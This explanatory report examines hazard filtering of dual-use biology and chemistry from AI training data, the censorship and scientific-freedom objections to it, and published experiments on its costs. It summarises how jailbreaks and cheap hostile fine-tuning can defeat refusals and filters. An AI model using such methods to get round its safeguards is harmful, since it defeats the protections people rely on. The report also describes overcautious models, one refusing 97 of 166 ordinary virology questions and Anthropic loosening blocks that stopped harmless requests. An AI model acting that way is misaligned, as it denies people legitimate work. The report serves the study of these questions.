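# Scientific freedom and censorship objections to removing dual-use science from AI models

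## What hazard filtering is and why scientists and free-speech advocates object to it

Hazard filtering means removing material about dangerous science from an AI model's training data before training begins, so that the model never learns from it. The filters that developers have described mostly target biology or, more broadly, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) knowledge. Developers filter to make a model less useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. Some scientists and free-speech advocates object, partly because the removed material includes ordinary research and partly because private companies decide what to remove.

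### How a model learns and where a filter acts

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer collects a very large body of text, called a pretraining corpus, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. The training software compares the prediction with the actual token, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. Over trillions of these corrections, the model learns facts as well as grammar, because some knowledge of chemistry improves its predictions of the next word in a chemistry textbook. These facts aren't stored in any one place, so nobody can simply locate and delete the information on anthrax in a finished model.

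Nobody chooses the contents of a training corpus document by document. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that European law requires, puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and academic, patent, legal and government sites. A collection that wide will include papers on viruses and toxins unless somebody removes them.

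Biological foundation models learn in much the same way from DNA, RNA or protein sequences. The nonprofit Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) describes training a model named Evo 2 on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. Protein models in the ESM family learn slightly differently, by predicting hidden amino acids in a protein from the rest. A model that does this well can also estimate which mutations a protein will tolerate.

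A hazard filter removes hazardous material from the corpus before training begins. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried the basic procedure at the AI company Anthropic and described it in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. A classifier, a program much smaller than the model, scores every document for harmfulness. The developer picks a threshold, discards everything that scores above it and trains a model from scratch on what remains. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more harmless documents by mistake (false positives). Filtering sequence data takes less judgment, because databases already label sequences with their source organism. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, could therefore define their exclusions as nested lists, from all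 viral proteins and their close relatives down to the proteins of influenza A alone.

Developers add refusals much later, after pretraining, by training the model to decline certain requests, and they often add a separate classifier that monitors conversations and blocks some of them. The model still holds the knowledge. Anthropic's current top models, Fable and Mythos, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can also change what it blocks after release. In August 2026 it cut the biology blocks on an earlier version, Fable 5, by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though dual-use work in virology and toxicology stayed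 off limits, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A developer that had filtered the biology out of the corpus would have to train the model further on the missing material, or supply that material with each question.

Unlearning is an attempt to get the effect of a filter after a model has already learned the hazardous material. The developer trains the model further to make it forget. One method runs the usual training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Another looks for the parts of the model that carry the knowledge and disrupts them. Chen and colleagues note that neither method is reliable, since people can often still extract the knowledge, and that the procedure may damage the model's other abilities. Maiwald and colleagues also report, in a review of earlier work, that a few hundred steps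 of hostile fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data) can restore the lost ability at negligible cost.

### What makes research dual-use

Dual-use research can do good and can also help someone cause serious harm. Most of it looks ordinary. A virologist who measures which mutations help a virus escape antibodies gives vaccine makers early warning, but the same measurements might interest someone who wants a virus that vaccines do not stop. Research on how organophosphates block an enzyme that nerves depend on has given farmers insecticides and doctors a way to treat farm workers poisoned by them, but nerve agents block the same enzyme. A security researcher who explains a flaw in a popular program lets its maker fix it, but also lets attackers target anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

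The overlap makes filters hard to design, because the hazard often depends on the reader's intent and a classifier can assess only the document. Chen and colleagues concede that general scientific ability helps malicious and legitimate users alike. They call it an open question how far a developer can target only the harmful information.

### Who filters

OpenAI is the clearest case of a large AI company using hazard filtering. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the two models' training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI has therefore applied the method both to GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

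Developers of biological models have been more open about filtering. Evo 2's developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, and Arc Institute cites ethics and safety as the reason. ESM3-open, the downloadable version of a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering the safeguard of choice for models of this kind and describe it as widespread in commercial language models, citing Google DeepMind's Gemma team among others. Some developers have used it to justify releasing weights at all, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

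Anthropic belongs on the list with a qualification. In published experiments, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without the filter, but those experiments do not commit the company to filtering its products.

The public record on filtering is thin for the newest models. The training-data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a general data-processing pipeline but no CBRN filter. OpenAI's separate summary of the training content refers to safety filtering without naming a hazardous subject. The matching section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 names only deduplication and classification as cleaning methods. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in that section for the November model. These documents don't show whether either company still filters. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people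 to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the nonprofit research group EleutherAI said that the big developers could certainly filter, "and who knows if they do it." Any list of companies that filter can include only those that have said so, so it is probably incomplete.

### Why developers do it

The developers' case for filtering is strong for open-weight models. A user can get past a model's refusals with a carefully written prompt (a jailbreak), and a thief who copies the weights can train the refusals away, but neither method can extract knowledge the model never had. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help a bomber even if it never refuses. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse, ban users and quickly tighten its safeguards, but it loses these defences once the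 weights are public. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune its gpt-oss models to get past refusals, and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Maiwald and colleagues warn that, without better safeguards, open-weight models may go on spreading the dual-use abilities of the most advanced systems a few months after those systems appear.

Filtering holds up better than refusal training or unlearning when an attacker has the weights. In the research paper behind EleutherAI's post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. Still, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in that study would cost less than $100 in computing, and that doing the same to their own largest protein model would cost about $80. Both estimates assume an attacker who already has suitable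 data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

Researchers are trying to make filtered knowledge harder to restore through fine-tuning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used medical knowledge as a test case, added a step to pretraining that pushes the model away from the unwanted text while it learns from a filtered corpus. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to match an unfiltered model on medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

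It is harder to tell how much protection filtering has given any released model. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biological and chemical misuse, as an attacker might, and concluded that the model still fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold. This result is reassuring about the model but is little evidence of how much the filter contributed, because, as EleutherAI pointed out, providers that report filtering had not published precise measurements of its effect.

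### What filtering leaves in place

A filter changes only the developer's copy of the data. Every paper it removes is still in journals, in libraries and on the web, and anyone who could read it before still can.

A filtered model can still use the removed material if somebody supplies the text. EleutherAI tested this with multiple-choice questions, written from the abstracts of scientific papers, about biology that is close to weapons-relevant work but not dangerous in itself. The filtered model did little better than chance without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model's score when the abstract was in the prompt. This matters more now that models can search the web, as OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to do.

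Both sides of the dispute rely on the fact that filtering a paper out of a model's training data does not withdraw it from publication. Defenders of filtering can cite this to answer the charge of censorship. Critics can reply that a determined wrongdoer will then find the paper anyway, and that researchers who had hoped to use the model for honest work lose the most.

### The objections

Critics make five main complaints about the practice.

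- Filters remove too much. Hazardous and legitimate research share a vocabulary and often a page, so critics expect a filter to take out work on vaccines or antidotes along with the text it is meant to catch.
- The gaps are hidden. A refusal at least tells users that they have hit a limit, whereas a filtered model may give a vague or wrong answer with no sign that the developer removed the subject. Philosophers would call this a threat to epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form beliefs by their own inquiry, which includes knowing what their sources leave out.
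- Filtering cuts against the norms of open science. Scientists publish so that anyone can check a result, dispute it or build on it, and critics fear that this becomes harder as researchers come to depend on tools that lack part of the literature.
- The people who decide answer to nobody outside the company. A few private developers choose which science a widely used model may learn, and a scientist whose field disappears from the corpus has no obvious place to appeal.
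- Filtering sets a precedent. A company that has built the machinery to find and remove one subject could retrain its classifier to remove another, such as a political controversy, either for its own reasons or under pressure from a government.

The developers chose to apply the filters described above themselves, and constitutional protections for speech, especially in the United States, mainly restrain governments. A company that leaves virology out of its training data may be acting unwisely without violating anyone's constitutional rights. If a government ordered the company to leave it out, that would raise additional legal issues, including whether the order was a prior restraint, which is a government order that stops expression before publication.

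## How filters remove legitimate research along with hazardous text

The complaint that filters remove too much is the easiest of the five to check, because one group of researchers has published each step of its filter, with samples of the text it deleted. Researchers at EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released the study, *Deep Ignorance*, in August 2025 and revised it in 2026. They trained a set of language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models had the same design and amount of training and differed only in their data, so the filter is the most likely cause of any large difference between them.

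### From keyword list to classifier

A filter needs examples of what to remove, and the researchers took theirs from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to weapons-relevant science but does not include it. Its creators had collected 24,453 papers related to the test's biology questions and, for contrast, another 66,360 on general biology, all from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research.

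The first stage was a keyword list. The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out scientific terms from the WMDP papers that would rarely appear in everyday text, then judge whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they dropped terms that were too common in general biology, but a term could stay even if 60% of its appearances were in ordinary biology papers. That left 6,178 terms. A random sample of 100 includes many virus names, but also "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme that laboratories worldwide use to copy DNA.

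A document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training corpus. About 92% of the main corpus passed this way. The rest could go on to a second stage, a classifier that the researchers had trained on 198,184 examples. These included the WMDP papers, the same papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, and web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier scored each document from 0 to 1. It processed long documents in chunks, and one chunk over the threshold was enough to remove the whole document.

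The researchers set the threshold at 0.0105, so the filter could remove a document even when the classifier rated it as almost certainly harmless. They chose this threshold because they preferred losing harmless text to letting hazardous text through.

The models first trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. In a second phase, they trained on another 50 billion tokens with a much larger share of academic papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. The "strong" filter used only the keyword list and deleted every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter added the classifier only in the second phase, which lowered the share removed to 4.96%. In the first phase, both filters used only the keyword list, and each removed about 34.5 million of 410 million documents.

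### What the filter deleted

An appendix includes a few randomly chosen documents that were deleted from each source in the second phase. Among them are a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease, a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients, a report on a possible drug target for patients whose bodies reject a transplanted lung, and Wikipedia's article on combination antibiotics. Some of the deleted documents had nothing to do with biology. The filter removed a Wikipedia page on a college basketball tournament, apparently because COVID-19 had cut the tournament short, and a news story about the effect of the Omicron variant on oil prices.

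All of these come from the weak filter, the more careful of the two pipelines, which checked each one with the classifier as well as the keyword list.

*Deep Ignorance* states that its filters "likely have high false-positive rates". The researchers judge most of the deletions from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, to be mistakes. They also suspect that translation exercises confused the classifier, which was trained only on English text. One deleted document was a set of French translations that mentioned drought monitoring. A couple of samples per source are too few to give an error rate, and the researchers did not measure one on the real corpus because that would have required labeling an enormous number of documents by hand.

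Another model they released gives a rough idea of the rate. For that model, they ran the classifier in both phases and raised its threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, the usual midpoint for a yes-or-no classifier. The share of documents removed fell to 0.94% in the first phase and 2.02% in the second. At that threshold, the classifier would have kept nearly nine in ten of the web documents that the keyword list deleted from the main models' training data. The classifier makes mistakes too, and it may have missed hazardous pages that didn't look like scientific papers, but that is still a lot of text to delete because of two words.

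### What the filter achieved

The argument for accepting these losses is that the filter worked. The researchers tested hazardous knowledge with two versions of the WMDP test, and random guessing would score 25% on either. The first was ordinary multiple choice, without the questions that other models had guessed correctly from the options alone. (Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test.) In the second, called cloze, the model never saw the four options together, and the researchers checked which answer it rated most probable. They dropped questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

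| | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-phase documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Second-phase documents removed | 0% | 4.96% | 9.36% |
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The filtered models fell to about chance on the cloze version. On multiple choice they stayed well above chance, possibly because models can learn tricks for that format. General ability barely changed, and *Deep Ignorance* reports the team's surprise that deleting close to a tenth of the data had so little effect on it. Because of this result, the team worried more about filters removing too little than too much.

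That conclusion is limited by how the researchers checked that the models had kept their benign knowledge. They left virology and medical genetics out of the scoring because those subjects overlap heavily with WMDP. The remaining tests included law, history, common sense, reading comprehension and basic biology. They show that a model can lose a lot of virology and immunology without getting worse in other areas, but they can't show whether it is still useful to a virologist.

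The filter's biggest advantage appeared when the researchers tried to restore the hazardous knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of the papers collected for WMDP. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered one, and they withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly defeated it, but the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

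The researchers call 10,000 steps of fine-tuning a fairly small amount in absolute terms. They think getting good data would be the attacker's main obstacle, since WMDP reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000. The filtered models could also still use hazardous material included in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the hazardous text.

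The team also tried to mislead the model rather than only leave it ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false biology and mixed the results into the second phase of training. This would trouble scientists much more than deletion, and it did not work. On several tests the misinformation raised the models' scores, perhaps because any text that resembled biology helped them guess.

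### Why rare hazards make for many mistakes

When hazardous text is rare, a filter can classify nearly every document correctly even though nearly all the documents it deletes are harmless.

Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95% of the hazardous documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

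- It correctly removes 95% of 1,000, which is 950 documents.
- It wrongly removes 5% of 999,000, which is 49,950 documents.
- It removes 50,900 in all, and 950 of those are hazardous, so its precision is 1.9%.

A much better classifier, with a tenth of the false positives, would still wrongly remove 4,995 documents. Precision would rise to about 16%, meaning about five of every six deletions would be mistakes. For at least half the deletions to be correct, the classifier could flag no more than about one in a thousand harmless documents.

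The filter in this example removes 49,950 documents, only 5% of the harmless text, but a filter could remove far more from a commercial model's corpus. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, with documents about as long as those in the EleutherAI corpus, would hold over 8 billion documents, and a false-positive rate of 0.5% would remove about 40 million of them.

The average also doesn't show that a filter removes more harmless text from some subjects than others. *Deep Ignorance* reports that on a labelled test set the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous papers with a precision of 58%. About 43% of the documents in that set were hazardous, far more than in any real corpus, and most of the harmless ones were general biology papers. The published figures imply that the list flagged more than half of the harmless documents, compared with about 8% of all documents in the whole web corpus. So a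 filter that looks only mildly wasteful to a developer who sees the average may be removing a large part of the literature that a biologist would want a model to be trained on.

### What counts as a hazardous document

This section has so far treated "hazardous" as a fact about a document that a classifier gets right or wrong, which is reasonable for clear cases. *Deep Ignorance* illustrates the filter with two of these: a sentence that begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen, which it should remove, and advice to cover your cough, which it should keep. Most of the deleted papers fall between these two examples.

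Filters remove legitimate research partly because the hazard often comes from combining pieces of information. A genome sequence and a general laboratory method may each be harmless alone, but a person who has both and knows how to use them is closer to something dangerous. A filter that scores one document at a time has to label each document hazardous or harmless, and neither label is quite right. Removing every document that could contribute to a dangerous combination would remove much of microbiology, but if the filter removes only documents that are dangerous alone, a reader or a capable model may be able to combine what remains into something dangerous.

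The hazard also depends on what readers already know or can easily look up. A detail familiar to every graduate student tells a trained virologist nothing new but might help a beginner, and it matters little once it is in every textbook.

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable the labels are in practice. The researchers looked for dual-use research among 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, where biologists share work before peer review. They suggest that developers could use the same method to decide what to leave out of a training corpus. A keyword search picked out 4.5% of the papers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then read the titles and abstracts of 1,000 of these and scored each paper three times, from 0 to 5, on 17 criteria, such as whether the work could help a pathogen infect new species. The researchers flagged the 23.2% of these 1,000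 papers that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

The method was good at separating biology that involves dangerous pathogens from biology that doesn't. Random papers that the keyword search had not selected scored close to zero. Among papers that did involve such pathogens, however, the model's scores often varied between runs. The researchers measured agreement across the three runs on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and 0.80 is the usual standard for firm conclusions. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80. Agreement was worst on routes for making or acquiring an agent (0.33) and on details of weaponization (0.40), which are the most important things for a weapons filter to recognize. The researchers devised those two categories themselves, and abstracts may contain too little information to judge them by. The scores also depended on which model assigned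 them. On average, GPT-4.1 gave the papers scores about six times as high as a second model, gpt-oss-120b, did.

The same method flagged a study of how a bat virus related to SARS-CoV-2 gets into human cells and evades their defences. Sharma and colleagues say the study has a legitimate public health goal and that the flag does not imply negligence. They may well be right on both points, but a training filter cannot record that judgment because it can only keep the paper or delete it.

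Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, compared a language model's internal state as it processed WMDP's hazardous biology questions with its state on ordinary virology questions from a general exam-style test. When they plotted the two sets, 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. The plot may exaggerate the overlap because it reduces thousands of dimensions to two, but their training text also suggests an overlap. They scored individual sentences in WMDP's collection of hazardous papers, and only about 40% passed their chosen threshold for hazard. By that measure, most of the text in the papers that EleutherAI's filter was trained to delete was background, method or discussion.

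The training data for the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* made it hard to distinguish hazardous text from harmless research on the same topic. When WMDP's makers assembled their harmless biology papers, they used keywords to exclude anything on the topics of the hazardous questions, so among the labelled papers, those topics appeared only in documents marked for removal. The classifier had few chances to learn what harmless writing on them looks like, except from web pages that Llama had labelled. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that real developers would have to decide carefully which borderline material to remove, but the researchers didn't attempt this themselves and relied on WMDP's distinction instead.

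Accepting that line means the error rate excludes legitimate research that the filter deletes by design. WMDP deliberately covers knowledge that is safe to publish, and every paper in its hazardous collection is biomedical research that anyone can look up, yet deleting one counts as a success. A better classifier would keep the basketball page, which the filter clearly flagged by mistake, but it would also more reliably delete the virology papers the filter was designed to catch, even though they are legitimate research.

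### Chemistry and computer security

Nearly all of the detailed public evidence concerns biology. Companies say they also filter for chemical weapons, but they have published much less about how. OpenAI's filters and the one that Chen and colleagues tested cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) subjects as a group. Fortune reports Stella Biderman's view that little is published because companies keep the details of pretraining secret, for competitive reasons and for fear of copyright claims, and few academic or nonprofit groups can afford the experiments.

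The EleutherAI study treated the other sciences as safe. Its classifier was trained on papers about chemistry, physics and even offensive computer security as examples of text to keep. Its error rates therefore do not directly measure how well a filter for nerve agents or malware would work.

Filters would probably cause similar trouble in chemistry. The keyword list that Sharma and colleagues used to search biology papers also includes chemical agents such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Removing every document that mentions it would remove factory safety manuals, advice on treating exposed workers, and much routine industrial chemistry. A filter that looked for synthesis instructions instead of names would do better, but reactions used to make weapons may also be used to make pesticides and medicines.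 It isn't publicly known how often real filters make these mistakes.

In computer security, the clearest public figures come from a much narrower filter. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes an antivirus scan of the training files for StarCoder 2, a model for writing computer code. The developers left out the virus signatures most likely to raise false alarms. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%, roughly a thousandth of the share that EleutherAI's keyword list removed from web text.

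The gap is so wide partly because the two filters have different targets. An antivirus signature matches a known piece of malicious code, which is a fairly definite object, but not a conference talk on how such code works or a bulletin on which flaw administrators should fix first. A developer who wanted a model that couldn't help with hacking would have to remove those too, and would run into the same overlap as in virology. The small StarCoder 2 figure shows that a filter can be narrow when its target is narrow, but it isn't evidence that a filter for offensive security knowledge would be narrow too.

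*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls changes to training data an effective way to limit what models know about cyber and biological attacks, but says experiments with such changes are expensive and error-prone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly lists filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the obstacles to this approach.

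### Whether better engineering would solve the problem

The EleutherAI team replies that it kept its filter deliberately simple, did little to tune it, and expects better filters to remove far less. *Deep Ignorance* calls better classification "a tractable engineering problem" and denies that the errors are an inherent limit of filtering.

This argument is convincing for plain mistakes, such as the removal of the basketball page. Building and running the full two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model, so a developer could use a far more capable classifier. The study also has some direct evidence that a filter can be more precise without giving up much safety. When the researchers used the classifier in both phases instead of the keyword list alone, cloze scores on the hazard test stayed near chance, at 25.7%, and the average on the general tests was 57.4%,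 compared with 55.5% under the strong filter. Deleting much of the text that the keyword list caught had evidently done nothing to protect the model.

The researchers released the model with the 0.5 threshold, which removed under 1% of the web text, but didn't include it in their main experiments, so the study doesn't show whether a filter that spares most of biology still works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it covers broad domains of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours. Removing only a small part of virology may therefore be less effective.

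Public results on filtering also conflict. In an online post, O'Brien, the study's lead author, welcomed Anthropic's similar findings but said they were hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI, and he called for more open research. A reader replied that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very clever, since a clever one that knew enough chemistry and biology ought to work out the rest. Maiwald and colleagues cite a little evidence against this view from experiments by Rathi and Radford, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more as models got larger. But those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If the reader is right about the strongest models, developers would have to filter more widely to get the same protection, and the losses to science would grow.

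Precision also matters more if developers adopt a hardening method such as DETER. If a harmless paper is mistakenly included in the text that DETER pushes a model away from, the model is trained against that paper rather than only missing it. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality in their experiments, so how much harm such mistakes do is still unknown.

Filtering also requires someone to decide where to draw the line between hazardous and legitimate research. Anthropic researchers face the same difficulty with GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. If so, even with a perfect classifier, someone would still have to decide which legitimate virology to give up.

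Training models to refuse hazardous questions, which some critics prefer to filtering, can also block legitimate ones. Lee and colleagues trained one model with a standard refusal method, and it also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. Their own method, which lets the model learn the hazardous material and marks it during training, cut that to 33. They also found that models that retained more knowledge of the hazardous subject refused more selectively, which counts against removing that knowledge. But their method assumes that the developer keeps the weights private, and the case for filtering is strongest when the developer releases them.

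The other common reply is that developers can put the harmless biology back. EleutherAI's team did something like this with the weak filter. They filled the gap in the second phase with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the models still trained on about as much science as before. This restores the amount of science but not the particular papers that were removed, such as the hepatitis B study.

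To restore the right papers, a developer has to know which deletions were mistakes, which is the same classification problem the filter faced. People can't do this by hand, because at one minute per document, one reviewer would need nearly 300 working years to check the 34.5 million web pages that the keyword list removed. A large language model could do it, though running it would cost money. It would probably classify pages about basketball and oil prices well, but it might give a different answer each time it classified the bat virus paper.

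Developers have to be selective about restoring the papers that the filter was meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that a developer could train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, while an outsider would still find it expensive. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that companies could give trusted users a database of such material for the model to consult. Either method would help an approved virologist, as long as the company runs the model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit the public version to approved users, so restoring the missing virology would give it to everyone who downloads the model and defeat the purpose of the filter.

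## What scientific ability models lose when hazardous knowledge is filtered out

To measure how much scientific ability a model loses to filtering, researchers need to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then give both the same tests. The number of deleted papers doesn't show the size of the loss. A filter might delete a thousand papers on hepatitis B and barely affect a model's answers about the disease, because textbooks and encyclopedias cover it too. Deleting thirty papers on an obscure virus might leave the model with almost nothing on the subject.

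### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues published Anthropic's test of a filter for CBRN weapons knowledge. They began by comparing six ways to score a document. The one that needed the least compute measured how densely a document mentioned names from a watch list. Another looked at pairs of adjacent words. Two more used a model trained on harmful text and flagged any document it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The remaining two were language models that scored each document directly. One was a small model trained on labelled examples, and the other was the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was prompted with written rules.

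The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had Claude write some. For the harmless set, it answered ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. For the harmful set, a version of Claude without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP. Claude with the written rules sorted the two sets best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The small trained model scored 0.94.

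Running Claude over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model and tried adding Claude as a second check. The filter stopped working with that check, and a model trained on its output did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt. They read samples of flagged documents and judged the flags correct, but gave no error rate. A high score on synthetic documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will sort real research papers correctly.

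The main experiment used only the small model, with pairs of models trained from scratch. Documents that the filter removed were replaced with others, so both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples. Any difference between the two was therefore due to which documents they learned from. A developer without spare data to replace the filtered documents might lose more scientific ability.

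Raising or lowering the threshold traded safety against usefulness. When the researchers set it too strictly, it mainly reduced the model's ability in natural science, which they measured with chemistry and biology exam questions. Writing and coding ability held up well, and the mathematics results were too noisy to show a pattern.

At the setting the researchers highlighted, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction. That percentage is correct for accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be from about 25% to 41%.

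If a model guesses at random whenever it hasn't learned an answer, then by these scores the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. The filter removed about a third of the knowledge, but there wasn't much to begin with. By the same measure, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half, lowering the score from 18 points above guessing to 9, although the two teams used different versions of the test.

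None of the harmless scores fell significantly at that setting, but the researchers could have highlighted any setting and picked one where those scores stayed about the same. Their result shows that a developer can remove some hazardous knowledge without visibly reducing harmless abilities, but not what else the model would lose if the developer removed most of that knowledge.

### Why general science tests miss specialist losses

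"No significant drop" is good news for a student revising for a biology exam. It tells a virologist much less.

The harmless science questions came from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exams. Kyle O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, says such tests check college-level understanding. Facts at that level appear in thousands of documents, so a model can still learn them after a filter deletes many research papers. But the result of one drug trial against one strain of a virus may appear in only two or three papers, and the model can't learn it if the filter deletes them all.

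An average score can also hide losses. Suppose an exam has 1,000 science questions, 20 of them on virology, and a filter lowers a model's virology score from 60% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The model now gets 5 of the virology questions right instead of 12, and its total score falls by 0.7 percentage points. Anyone looking only at the total would probably put that down to chance, even though the model has lost everything it knew about virology.

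The experimental models were also small, and a model that scores 33.7% on WMDP has little specialist biology knowledge for a filter to remove. A far more capable model would have more to lose, and the small experiment can't show how much. Scientists may also want a model to find contradictions between papers or suggest why an experiment failed, and both tasks draw on details that multiple-choice questions rarely cover.

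These points don't prove that filtering badly hurts specialists. They show that the usual tests would probably miss it if it did.

### Why Anthropic decided against filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, later described filtering much less favourably than the company's published experiment had. In a post on X, he explained why Anthropic had decided that filtering was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. The post is probably from early 2026, judging by O'Brien's reply, which describes his own August 2025 paper as last year's work and looks ahead to the second half of 2026.

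Wei granted that filtering, if it worked, would protect against jailbreaks and stolen weights. But when Anthropic removed only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons, the models' abilities in those areas changed relatively little. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making models "much less useful for science". He wasn't sure the lower risk would be worth that loss.

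Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with search engines and other tools. Anthropic tried filtering for that too and found it didn't give enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that monitor conversations, which it can update when a new kind of attack appears. Wei didn't rule out filtering for other subjects, particularly those with few legitimate uses.

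His account and the published experiment can be reconciled. Removing a third of a small amount of knowledge is a clear effect in an experiment, but a company that wants its model to be of no real help to a weapons maker could fairly call it small. To remove more, the company would have to filter more strictly, at the settings where Chen and colleagues saw chemistry and biology suffer. On this reading, the published experiment used filtering mild enough to do little harm to scientific ability, while Wei was describing the greater losses from stricter filtering. That is an inference, since Anthropic hasn't published the later work.

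O'Brien's main objection was that nobody outside Anthropic could check it. He was glad that Wei had shared the company's experience, but he listed several things that readers would need to know before changing their minds about filtering:

- how far knowledge of neighbouring, legitimate science fell compared with the dangerous knowledge
- whether the filter was a simple list of banned words or something more careful
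- whether Anthropic replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects, which had prevented most of the damage in his own project
- whether the tests resembled textbook questions or were realistic tasks designed by experts
- whether the company ran these experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones

He cited his own, more encouraging results but agreed that a naive filter would struggle to be precise. He said too little was publicly understood to tell how precise a good filter could be. EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, had wanted to study how the effects of filtering change with model size but lacked the computing power.

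O'Brien's questions are fair, and Wei's post can't settle the matter without answers to them. The post is still some evidence, because Anthropic had good reason to want filtering to work. Filtering would have protected the company against both jailbreaks and theft. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep its models good at biology, which may have made it quicker to give up on filtering. Wei was also writing about models that Anthropic runs on its own servers, where it has other defences. A developer that releases its weights has fewer alternatives and might reasonably accept a larger loss of scientific ability.

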